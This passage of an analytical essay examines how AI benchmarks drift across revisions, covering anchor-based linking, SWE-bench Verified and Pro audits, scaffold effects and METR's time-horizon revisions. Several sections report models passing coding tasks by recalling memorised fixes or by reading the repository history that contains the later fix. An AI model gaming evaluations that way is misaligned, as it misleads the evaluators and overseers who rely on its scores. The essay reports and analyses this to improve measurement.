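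AI evaluations also have few models to use as test-takers. The difficulty of an item that half the test-takers get right has a standard error of at least 1/√(0.25n) logits, where n is the number of test-takers. For 20 models, that is about 0.45 logits. If two versions have each had 20 different models, chance alone would make an anchor's difficulty appear to shift by about 0.63 logits, which is more than the 0.6 in the link error example, so the maintainers could not tell whether any anchor had really changed. PISA avoids this problem by pooling 500 students from each OECD country when it estimates difficulties. Running each of the 20 models a hundred times would give precise results for those models but would not increase the number of test-takers.

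Many models are also related, because developers release several sizes of one model, build new models on old ones and train on similar text. Related models tend to fail on the same items. If 20 models come from five families of four, and results within a family have a correlation of 0.8, the 20 are equivalent to about 6 independent models by a standard formula, 20/(1 + 3 × 0.8). A link based on five versions of one developer's model may be wrong for other developers' models.

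Revising GSM8K affected models unevenly. Truong and colleagues report that about 8.8 per cent of its items had errors, such as ambiguous wording or marking that accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". When they compared 11 models before and after removing these items, DeepSeek-R1 went from ninth place to second as its score rose from 80.9 to 94.6 per cent, while the other ten models gained 0.8 points on average. A link between the versions based on those ten would have put DeepSeek-R1 about 13 points too low. Removing the items cannot explain the whole rise, because even if DeepSeek-R1 had failed every one of them, its score on the rest would have been only 88.7 per cent (80.9/91.2). The marking of the remaining items probably changed as well, so the published comparison seems to mix two revisions.

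Leaked anchors are a more serious problem for AI evaluations than for school tests. Anchors have to stay in use for years, so they have more time than new items to reach the training data. When only some have leaked, a plot of the shifts in anchor difficulty usually reveals it. If 10 of 40 anchors become 2 logits easier and the rest stay the same, the plot would show two separate groups, and the standard deviation of the shifts would be 0.87. The link error would be only 0.14, but the actual bias would be 0.5. Maintainers should therefore check the individual shifts before trusting the link error, and remove anchors that have clearly leaked. If all the anchors may have leaked, maintainers need private ones.

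### Backfilling or freezing

Inspect Evals is a public collection of evaluations for Inspect, the testing software of the UK's AI Security Institute. Each task has a version made up of a number and a letter, such as 3-A. Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* explains that the number goes up when a change could affect scores, such as a new prompt, dataset, time limit or scoring rule. The letter changes when only the commands for running the task are different. Results from 3-A are therefore comparable with those from 3-B, but may not be with those from 4-B.

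The guide's example is MLE-bench, which tests whether AI agents can do machine-learning work. Version 3-A, from 19 February 2026, skipped a competition that was no longer available. A week later, version 4-B raised the time limit to six minutes per sample. An agent with more time may do better, so an evaluator who tested GPT-4o on version 3 and GPT-5 on version 4 could mistake the effect of the longer limit for progress.

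The guide offers two solutions. Backfilling means running the older model again on the new version, and freezing means running the newer model on the old version. Its scores are only illustrations, but together they fill in all four combinations:

| | Version 3 | Version 4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.909 | 0.920 |
| GPT-5 | 0.940 | 0.955 |

Comparing across versions gives GPT-5 a lead of 0.046. Backfilling reduces it to 0.035 and freezing to 0.031. The standard errors range from 0.044 to 0.07, so any of these leads could be noise.

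Backfilling is usually the better choice because the new version includes the repairs. It requires more runs as the number of older models grows, and it is impossible for models that no longer exist. Freezing needs only one new run and works even if the old model is gone. But it preserves the old version's faults, and the software the tasks depend on may eventually stop working. If the revision changed the construct, backfilling compares models on the new construct, while freezing compares them on the old one.

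Neither method alone shows whether the revision affected all models alike. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* recommends checking this by running anchor systems on both versions, with the same tasks where possible. If the shifts are uneven or the systems' ranking changes, maintainers should treat the two versions as separate series. The proposal does not give a threshold for "approximately uniform" shifts, but Dorans and Holland's measure could be used to set one. Under the proposal, if the anchor systems are complete agents, each with its own tools and prompts, the link applies to complete agents and not to the models inside them.

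Moses warns that some of the most serious linking problems arise when people estimate a link in one group and apply it to another. If five old anchor models all score below 10 per cent on a harder new version, their results are almost no help in estimating how the revision affects models that score 70 per cent. The anchor set should therefore cover the range of scores in which the maintainers want to draw the trend, and include models from several developers.

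### The 2014 Standards

The 2014 edition of the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published by three American professional associations for educational research, psychology and educational measurement, has rules for revised tests. Anyone who claims that scores from two versions are interchangeable should give a clear rationale and supporting evidence. If they have equated the scores, they should describe the method and its accuracy. If they used anchor items, they should report how well these represent the test. When tests are too different to equate, anyone who links their scores should give direct evidence that the scores are comparable and state which population this applies to.

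The rule most relevant to construct drift covers changes to a test's specifications, which set out its content and format. Under it, developers should identify the changes and tell users that converted scores may not be strictly equivalent, even after statistical linking. If the changes are substantial, developers should either report scores on a new scale or clearly warn users that the new scores are not directly comparable with earlier ones. PISA followed the same principle when it introduced a new mathematics scale in 2003, before this edition appeared.

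The Standards do not bind AI developers, but they set a useful minimum. The τ²-bench release notes would not have met it, because they lacked a warning about comparability. Inspect Evals' version numbers provide that warning automatically, but they do not show how much a change affects scores. A user who sees the version go from 3 to 4 still has to run some models on both versions to find out.

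## SWE-bench from 2023 to 2026

SWE-bench tests whether AI models can fix real software problems. It is one of the most widely quoted measures of coding ability, and OpenAI has used it to judge how much its models can do without human help. Since 2023 the name has covered at least five sets of tasks. The rule for counting a task as solved has stayed almost the same, but the tasks, the scaffolds and the limits on the models' work have changed.

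### From the original set to Pro

SWE-bench's tasks come from GitHub, a website where programmers develop software together. Users report problems there as "issues", and programmers propose code changes to fix them. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that each task is built from a resolved issue in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to write its own fix.

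A task then counts as solved only if the code passes every test in two hidden groups. Tests in the first group fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. The second group checks that the fix has not broken anything else, using tests that pass on the old code and should still pass afterwards.

The original set has 2,294 tasks. SWE-bench Lite is a deliberately easier subset. In August 2024, the best agents solved 43 per cent of Lite and 20 per cent of the full set. Many of the original tasks were unfair. In one, a user complained that a function ignored one of its settings. The hidden tests required the fix to display a warning with the exact wording that programmers had agreed on in a discussion the model could not see.

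OpenAI and the SWE-bench team released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 to remove such tasks. They had 93 developers check 1,699 randomly chosen tasks, with three developers for each. The developers rated how unclear the issue was and how likely the tests were to reject a valid fix. They removed any task in which even one developer found a serious problem, which eliminated 68.3 per cent of them. The final 500 include as many of the longer tasks as possible and a random selection of the rest.

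GPT-4o solved 16 per cent of the original tasks and 33.2 per cent of the Verified ones, so the revision alone added 17 points. To check whether Verified just had easier tasks, OpenAI compared scores on tasks of similar estimated difficulty. Scores were still higher on Verified, which suggests that the filter had removed unfair tasks at every level. Scores on Lite did not rise within difficulty levels, so its higher overall scores came from easier tasks.

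The filter also removed many tasks that a model could solve. If all the rejected tasks had been impossible, GPT-4o would have scored about 50 per cent on the remaining tasks (16/0.317). It scored 33.2 per cent, which implies that it had solved roughly 8 per cent of the rejected tasks.

Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers, released SWE-bench Pro in September 2025, when the best agents were solving over 70 per cent of Verified. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,865 tasks from 41 projects. Of these, 731 are public, 858 are held back to check for overfitting, and 276 come from the private code of startups. The public and held-back tasks come from projects with copyleft licences, which restrict how others can reuse the code. Deng and colleagues hoped these restrictions would discourage AI developers from training on it.

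| | Original | Lite | Verified | Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 2,294 | Subset of the original | 500 | 731 public, 1,134 private |
| Projects | 12 | From the same 12 | The same 12 | 41 |
| Languages | Python | Python | Python | Python, Go, JavaScript, TypeScript |
| Filtering | Resolved issues with tests | Easier tasks kept | Tasks with unclear issues or unfair tests removed | Small fixes removed, unclear descriptions rewritten |
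| Scoring | Both groups of hidden tests | Same | Same | Same |

Pro changed the construct as well as the difficulty. In Verified, 161 of the 500 fixes alter only one or two lines. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) cites an Amazon analysis that classified 87 per cent of the tasks as bug fixes. Pro's changes average 107 lines across four files, and many add new features. Pro also gives the model a list of requirements and, where necessary, the names that the tests expect. Verified therefore mostly measures small repairs based on a user's report, while Pro measures larger pieces of work based on a specification. GPT-5 scored 23.3 per cent on Pro when the benchmark came out.

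Even specialists confuse the SWE-bench task sets. In February 2026 the SWE-bench team re-ran current models with a single scaffold. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, first described the results as scores on the 2,294 original tasks, then corrected this to the 500 Verified tasks.

### The audit of Verified

By early 2026 progress on Verified had slowed, with the top score rising only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the test. Its researchers selected the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4 per cent of them were flawed:

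- Narrow tests (35.5 per cent) required a particular way of writing the fix. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the issue never mentions, so any fix without a function of that name failed.
- Wide tests (18.8 per cent) checked for more than the issue asked. One task described a single fault in a mathematics library, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.
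- The other 5.1 per cent had miscellaneous problems.

OpenAI also looked for contamination by having GPT-5 question three models over 15 turns per task to try to get them to reveal details of the fixes. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced some of these details. Gemini recited details of a task and the exact code change when given only the task's ID. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting called `edit_only` that the issue didn't specify, and the model's written reasoning mentioned both the setting and the software version that introduced it.

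About 82 of the 138 audited tasks were flawed, which is 16.4 per cent of the full 500. A model that solved every sound task and none of the flawed ones would score about 84 per cent. This is an estimate of the highest score possible without memorised answers. A model could exceed it by guessing a missing name, and OpenAI called some of the flawed tasks extremely difficult rather than impossible. The audit may also have missed flaws in the other 362 tasks, since o3 could have solved some of those from memory.

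Several models have since passed that ceiling. Morph, which sells tools for AI coding, lists developers' results of 95.0 per cent for Claude Fable 5, 93.9 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview and 88.6 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8. A score of 95 per cent means solving 475 of the 500 tasks. Only about 418 are sound, so Fable 5 must have passed at least 57 or so of the roughly 82 flawed ones. The most likely explanation for many of these passes is that the model had memorised the original fixes, which supply the details that the issue leaves out. Better guessing may explain a few, and evaluators may have repaired some of the tests. At the top of the scale, Verified probably now measures memory more than programming, although its tasks have hardly changed since 2024.

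Earlier estimates of the error rate were lower. In June 2025 Brand and Denain put it at 5 to 10 per cent after examining 40 tasks that none of the five leading systems could solve and judging 14 of them invalid. OpenAI reviewed more than three times as many tasks, with more reviewers for each, so its figure is probably better. Both groups concentrated on the tasks that models failed, where flaws are most common. As models solve the sound tasks, a growing share of the unsolved ones is broken. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench saw this when they gathered the hardest tasks from more than 30 benchmarks and rejected about a third as broken.

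OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores and recommended Pro, where its check for contamination had found fewer and milder cases.

### The audit of Pro

OpenAI retracted the recommendation less than five months after making it and did not name a replacement. Scores on Pro's public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months, and OpenAI decided to audit that set too. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. Agents built on Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, investigated each flagged task before a researcher made the final decision, and five engineers separately reviewed the same tasks. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which OpenAI published in July 2026, reports that the agent-assisted review found 200 broken tasks (27.4 per cent of all 731) and the engineers found 249 (34.1 per cent).

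Three of the four kinds of flaw usually make a task harder: overly strict tests, incomplete instructions, and misleading instructions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions called for one space where the hidden test expected two. The fourth kind, tests that check too little, makes a task easier. The engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4 per cent of all tasks and the agents in 4.1 per cent, which accounts for most of the gap between the two reviews. Without these tasks, both reviews put the share that block honest solutions at 23 to 25 per cent. Honest solutions can therefore score at most about 75 to 77 per cent on Pro, below the 80.3 per cent that prompted the audit.

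Models could score above the estimated ceiling by looking up the answer, because Pro's test environments contained each project's full history, including the later change that fixed the problem. According to Morph, a user who checked 100 tasks in March 2026 found that Claude Opus 4.6 had exploited the history in 21 per cent of them. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, later re-ran Pro with the history hidden and internet access restricted. Hyrax (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8's score then fell from 87.1 to 73.0 per cent, just below the estimated ceiling.

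Cursor had also found that Opus 4.8 retrieved the fix in 63 per cent of the tasks it solved. If it had been unable to solve any of these by itself, its score would have fallen to about 32 per cent without retrieval. It evidently could solve most of them by itself, so the share of copied answers is a poor estimate of how much copying raised the score.

Scale AI released a second version of Pro's public set in September 2026, with 642 tasks. Morph notes that the usual download command now fetches the new set unless the user requests the old one. If all 642 tasks come from the original 731, the new set still includes at least 111 of the tasks that OpenAI's agents judged broken, though they may have been repaired. Scale AI reports that the reference fixes pass all the new tests. This check is necessary, but it would miss a test that requires a function name the task doesn't mention, because the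 reference fix contains that name.

### Tests that are too strict and tests that are too weak

A test that is too strict rejects correct fixes and lowers the score. A test that is too weak accepts wrong fixes and raises it. If c is the share of tasks that a model really solves, r the share of correct fixes that the tests reject, and a the share of wrong fixes that they accept, then

measured score = c(1 − r) + (1 − c)a

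Datacurve, a company with a rival benchmark, audited Pro in May 2026. Morph reports that it found the tests rejecting correct fixes 24 per cent of the time and accepting wrong ones 8.5 per cent of the time. With those rates, the formula gives:

| Tasks really solved | Measured score |
|---|---|
| 10% | 15% |
| 26% | 26% |
| 50% | 42% |
| 90% | 69% |

The tests accept some wrong fixes and reject some correct ones, so they overstate the scores of weak models, which submit many wrong fixes, and understate those of strong models. The two errors cancel for a model that really solves about 26 per cent of the tasks. The errors would also make progress look slower than it was, because a real improvement from 10 to 90 per cent would appear as a gain of 54 points instead of 80.

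The formula assumes that the two rates are the same for every model, which is false at the top of the leaderboard. With r at 24 per cent, even a perfect programmer would score only 76 per cent, but Morph lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 89.9 per cent. A model that remembers or finds the original fix also reproduces the arbitrary details that strict tests require, so those tests rarely reject its work, though they do reject some correct solutions written independently.

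Repairs also affect some models more than others. Loosening overly strict tests raises strong models' scores most, because the tests had rejected more of the correct fixes these models write, while tightening weak tests lowers weak models' scores most. A maintainer who made only one of these changes would alter the score gap between old and new models.

### The same tasks under different conditions

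Much of the rise on Pro between 2025 and 2026 came from changes in elicitation. The runs behind GPT-5's original score of 23.3 per cent limited each attempt to $2 and 50 turns, a turn being one action by the model and the response to it. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro*, the page that hosts the benchmark's code, acknowledges that these limits held models back and announces new runs with a limit of 250 turns and no cost limit. GPT-5 scores 41.8 per cent on the current leaderboard, Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*. This 18.5-point rise equals almost a third of the 57-point rise that OpenAI reported. The model was the same in both cases, though a different reasoning setting may account for some of the rise.

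The leaderboard still includes some runs with the old limits, which probably explains why GPT-5.2, at 29.9 per cent, is 12 points behind the older GPT-5. Mixing the two kinds of run can also distort comparisons between Pro's sets of tasks. Morph compares GPT-5's 41.8 per cent on the public tasks with its 14.9 per cent on the startups' private code, a fall of 27 points. In Scale Labs' own like-for-like comparison, GPT-5's score fell only 8 points, from 23.1 to 14.9 per cent.

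Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently of the developers, made a similar change to its evaluation on Verified. On 12 February 2026 it moved to version 2.0.0, with a new scaffold, new test environments and new token limits, and re-ran key models. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that performance improved "significantly" but does not give the old and new scores side by side. The default chart leaves out earlier results, which keeps readers from treating scores from before and after the change as one series but also hides how much the scores shifted.

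gu-log's *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified* (2026) gives Epoch AI's score for GPT-5.1 as 68 per cent, against the 76.3 per cent that OpenAI reported. This compares two evaluators, not Epoch AI's old and new versions. Other changes of scaffold on Verified do have figures for the same model on both sides. The GPT-5.2 results below come from Tabbit's copy of the official leaderboard and those for Claude Sonnet 4.5 from Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Verified (SWE-Agent Metrics)*. Brand and Denain collected the rest.

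| Model | Change of scaffold | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (high) | mini-SWE-agent 1.17.2 to 2.0.0 | 71.8% | 72.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | mini-SWE-agent to SWE-agent | 68.4% | 76.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Standard to custom | 62.3% | 70.2% |
| GPT-4o | SWE-agent to Agentless | 23% | 33.2% |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | Epoch AI's 2025 scaffold to Agentless | 33% | 57.6% |

The before and after figures sometimes come from different evaluators, so the scaffold may not explain all of each difference. The differences range from 1 point, for the update to mini-SWE-agent, to almost 25. In its newsletter, Epoch AI estimates that switching scaffolds changes scores on Verified by up to 11 per cent for GPT-5 and 15 per cent for Kimi K2 Thinking. It considers the scaffold the largest single influence on a score and finds that weaker models depend on it more. Brand and Denain observed that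 some models often failed to use the tools in Epoch AI's earlier scaffold at all, which may explain why DeepSeek R1 gained so much.

A change of scaffold can also reverse a ranking. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research organisation, ran models on Pro with Terminus-2, a scaffold that gives them only a command line. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* sets its results beside the developers' own:

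| Model | Terminus-2 | Codex | Developer's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.7% | – | 53.4% |

Claude Opus 4.6 leads GPT-5.4 by 6 points on the common scaffold and trails it by 4 in the developers' figures. The common scaffold keeps conditions equal, while the developers' figures are closer to what customers get, since OpenAI builds its models to work with Codex. A trend line has to use one or the other throughout. For the nano model, switching from Terminus-2 to Codex halfway along the line would look like a gain of almost 15 points.

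Evaluators have also run different numbers of Verified's 500 tasks, because some tasks fail on their computers for technical reasons. OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5, Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Epoch AI uses 484. The effect on scores is small. Epoch AI calculates that leaving out its 16 tasks would lower one GPT-5 Mini score from 59.9 to 59.8 per cent, and could change any score by at most 3.2 points.

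Scores also depend on computing resources such as memory. In February 2026 Anthropic ran one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, the test of command-line work, with six different limits on those resources. *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that the model scored 6 points higher with no limit than with the strictest one. Raising the limit to about three times the recommended resources mainly prevented crashes and barely changed scores. Beyond that, the model solved tasks it previously could not, because it could install large packages and run demanding programs.

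At that point the limit affects what the benchmark measures. One Terminal-Bench task requires a statistical model. Some AI models start by installing a large set of standard tools, which fails if memory is short, while others write the code for the mathematics themselves and need very little memory. Raising the limit therefore shifts the reward from economical programming to making full use of the machine. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where scores on 227 tasks rose by 1.54 points with five times the memory. Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leads under 3 points unless they know that the models ran under the same conditions.

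### What counts as solved

Every version of SWE-bench counts a task as solved when the hidden tests pass. In a software project, a fix succeeds when the maintainers, the people responsible for the code, accept it. To compare these standards, METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers from three of the projects in Verified to review 296 AI-written fixes as if deciding whether to accept them. The fixes came from five models and covered 95 tasks, and METR did not tell the maintainers who or what had written them.

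The maintainers also reviewed 47 human fixes that the projects had accepted years before, and approved only 68 per cent of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by that figure, so a model with fixes accepted for 34 per cent of tasks would score 50. Even on this more generous scale, the models scored 24 points lower with the maintainers than with the automated tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests.

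The maintainers often objected to the quality of the code, for example because it ignored a project's conventions. The tests were never meant to check style, so these objections do not make them wrong. But the tests were too weak to catch some fixes that did not solve the reported problem or broke other parts of the program. The models had one attempt and no feedback, while a human programmer can usually revise a fix after a review, so METR does not conclude that the models are incapable of acceptable work.

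METR also had the maintainers review a few fixes that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found a wrongly rejected fix for only one task. The apparent conflict with OpenAI's finding that overly strict tests are common arises because the two studies measured different things. OpenAI examined the hardest tasks and asked whether their tests could reject a correct fix. METR counted a rejection as wrong only if the maintainers would accept the fix, and they turned down many fixes that had passed the tests. METR's figure therefore probably understates how often the tests are too strict.

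The gap between the two standards may also be growing. Scores based on the maintainers' decisions rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than scores based on the tests (standard error 5.5). When METR included only models that had been the best at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1), so the evidence for a slower trend is weak. Individual model upgrades can still look quite different under the two standards. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on 60 of the 95 tasks, compared with 51 for its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the maintainers accepted hardly any more of its fixes.

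## METR's time horizon after its tasks were changed

A SWE-bench score is the percentage of tasks solved, so scores on different sets of tasks are not directly comparable. METR instead measures a model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR changed many of its tasks in January 2026, and the recent part of the trend in time horizons became steeper. In principle, changing the tasks should not break the trend, because an hour is equally long in any test.

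### From human times to a horizon

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can mark the answers. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the dashboard where it publishes results, describes the procedure:

1. METR pays skilled professionals to do each task as fast as they can and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Times of 1 hour and 4 hours, for example, give 2 hours. If there are no usable times, METR relies on an estimate.
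2. The AI model attempts each task several times, using a scaffold that METR has chosen for it, and passes or fails each time. Reviewers look for runs that passed by exploiting the marking.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time.
4. The time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

The curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp[−β(log h − log t)])

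where t is the human time for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1 and the horizon is 2 hours, the model has an 80 per cent chance on a half-hour task, 67 per cent on a one-hour task and 20 per cent on an eight-hour task.

This is the item response formula with log h as the ability and log t as the difficulty. Other tests have to estimate difficulty from the test-takers' answers, so they need anchor items to link two versions. METR bases difficulty on how long a task takes humans, so it doesn't need anchors as long as human time has the same relation to AI difficulty in both versions.

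A model with a two-hour horizon is predicted to succeed about half the time on tasks that take people two hours. The model itself usually needs less time, since AI agents are usually several times faster than people. Its chance of success also varies from task to task. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

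### The January 2026 revision

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53, which brought the total from 170 to 228. The new tasks came from HCAST, a larger collection the first version had used only in part. Most of the removals and alterations dealt with confusing descriptions, faulty marking, or tasks a model could pass by cheating. For 26 of the altered tasks, METR changed the human completion time, which changes the difficulty the formula assigns to them. The other 102 tasks, fewer than half of the new set, stayed the same.

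METR also moved from Vivaria, its own testing software, to Inspect. It re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the others were no longer available, some would have needed a very different scaffold, and some had been too far behind the best models to affect the trend. METR lists old and new estimates for seven models, in minutes, with 95 per cent confidence intervals:

| Model | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 | Change |
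|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) | +7% |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44–144) | 101 (58–170) | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |

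All the new estimates except the one for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fall within the old intervals. This is only limited reassurance, because the intervals show how much an estimate might vary with an entirely different set of tasks. The two versions share many tasks, so their estimates should agree much more closely. The changes also follow a pattern, with estimates falling for both older models and rising for all five newer ones.

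### A steeper line since 2023

The changes made progress look faster. For models released since 2023, the horizon's doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. Doubling every 165 days multiplies the horizon by about 4.6 a year, while doubling every 131 days multiplies it by about 6.9. Over three years, those factors grow to about 100 and 330.

| Models included | Doubling time, version 1.0 | Doubling time, version 1.1 |
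|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (partly old estimates) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR described progress since 2023 as 20 per cent more rapid, but the number of doublings per year rose by 26 per cent. The doubling time shrank by roughly 20 per cent. Extrapolating from Claude Opus 4.5 would have put a horizon of one working month (167 hours) at March 2028 with version 1.0 and September 2027 with version 1.1.

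For the seven models in the table, a straight line through the logarithms of the old estimates gives a doubling time of about 174 days, and a line through the new ones gives about 138. This suggests that the difference between the two trends since 2023 did not arise from their somewhat different sets of models. Updating only the two GPT-4 estimates would reduce the 174 days to 146, so about three quarters of the steepening among the seven comes from these two models, the oldest in the table.

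METR noted that the new doubling time lies within the old confidence interval, but that this interval is too generous for comparing versions with so many tasks in common. The old doubling time of 165 days lies just outside the new interval. METR concluded that the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. It disclosed this small construct drift and accepted it, considering the better task set "worth this slight change in the quantity being estimated".

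The trend since 2019 hardly changed, largely because of how METR constructed it. METR had not run GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new tasks, so it combined their old estimates with the new ones for later models. Those three points were therefore the same in both fits, and they strongly affect the slope because they are years earlier than the rest. Lowering the GPT-4 estimates makes a line that starts in 2023 steeper, because they are at its beginning, but it mostly shifts a line that starts in 2019 down, because they are near its middle. The combined trend did become slightly less straight, but its doubling time could not show that the recent part had steepened.

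Using a stitched trend also means assuming that the revision would not have changed the oldest estimates. Thomas Kwa, a main author on the 2025 paper, argues in a note for METR that errors in those estimates matter little. Horizons have grown so much since GPT-2 that the slope over six years is much the same whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds. This is a good defence of the long-run figure, but it does not apply to the much shorter trend since 2023.

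### The new testing software

METR checked how much of the change came from the move to Inspect. It ran five models on the old tasks with both kinds of software, and three of them on the new tasks as well. Those three have results for all four combinations, in minutes:

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
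| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

On the old tasks, GPT-4o and o3 solved significantly more under Vivaria than under Inspect, and METR thinks the scaffold it used with Vivaria suited them slightly better. On the new tasks, the software made little difference to any of the three models. With either software, the new tasks raised o3's horizon and lowered GPT-4o's, so they explain more of the steepening than the move to Inspect does.

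A change of a third in a strong model's time horizon could be due to chance. On the old tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 122 minutes under Vivaria and 164 under Inspect, but the difference in its success rates was not statistically significant.

### The correction of March 2026

On 3 March 2026 METR changed the horizons again, this time without altering any tasks or running any models. Alexander Barry explains in a research note for METR that the fitting procedure had included a penalty on large values of β, which made every curve too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered the 50 per cent horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent and affected earlier models less, so the change must have flattened the trend a little.

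The estimates for the strongest models were distorted most because these models pass most of METR's tasks. Few tasks are hard enough to show where their success rate drops below half, so the 50 per cent point depends heavily on the shape of the curve over shorter tasks. A curve that is too shallow reaches 50 per cent at too long a task length and so overstates the horizon.

Barry found that a model can get a shorter time horizon by performing better. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, even though it occasionally failed tasks that take people only a few minutes. When he changed the data so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, its horizon fell to 9 hours. Without the failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve was steeper and crossed 50 per cent success at a shorter task length.

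METR could apply the correction to every model, including retired ones, because it had kept their results on each task.

### Whether human time is a natural unit

Most benchmark scores have no natural unit. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that they can show which of two models is better but not how much better. Going from 60 to 70 per cent might take a small improvement, and going from 70 to 80 a huge one. Showing that progress is speeding up requires a scale on which equal steps represent equal improvements, and Lewis thinks AI capability has no such scale.

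The newsletter Understanding AI uses human task times to compare GPT-2, which could do tasks that take programmers about two seconds, with GPT-5, which could do tasks of around three hours. It calculates that GPT-5's tasks are 5,400 times "harder". Percentage scores do not allow this comparison, because a test that suits one of these models would be useless for the other. But the ratio depends on the version of METR's time horizon. It is about 4,100 with GPT-5's estimate from version 1.0 and 6,400 with its estimate from version 1.1.

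A time horizon is measured in hours of human work, but it also depends on how hard tasks of a given length are for AI, which varies greatly with the type of task. Kwa reports in his METR note that horizons for mathematics are fairly similar to those for software, while horizons for operating a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter. Adding a few of these computer-use tasks to METR's set would lower every model's horizon, even if METR had timed people perfectly.

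The horizon depends on the type of work even within software. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's data with horizons that OpenAI and Google measured on their own staff's work. At 80 per cent success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 and 41 times as long as the measured ones. Naam concludes that charts like METR's badly overstate what AI can do. The gap is good evidence that METR's horizons do not apply to ordinary research work, where tasks are less clearly defined. It is weaker evidence about METR's trend on its own tasks, because the long horizons were extrapolated from another index, not measured by METR.

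In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested the time horizon as a unit of measurement, using METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. METR's formula assumes that difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian replaced that line with a flexible curve fitted to the data. Difficulty did rise in nearly a straight line over most of the range, but it barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The curve also predicted success on unseen tasks better than a straight line did, mainly for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

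Both GPT-4 versions are in that range, which probably helps explain why their estimates moved so much. If tasks of 4 and 8 minutes are about equally hard for AI, a slight drop in the success rate can cut a horizon from 8 minutes to 4, so the 57 per cent fall may reflect only a small change in measured ability. The GPT-4 estimates account for most of the steepening among the seven models, so much of that steepening comes from the range where task length is least informative about difficulty for AI.

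Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly. The horizons may therefore track ability on METR's tasks well, even where the minutes are not literally right. But an ability scale would need anchors to stay comparable when the tasks change, and measuring in human time was supposed to make anchors unnecessary.

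### Long tasks with estimated times

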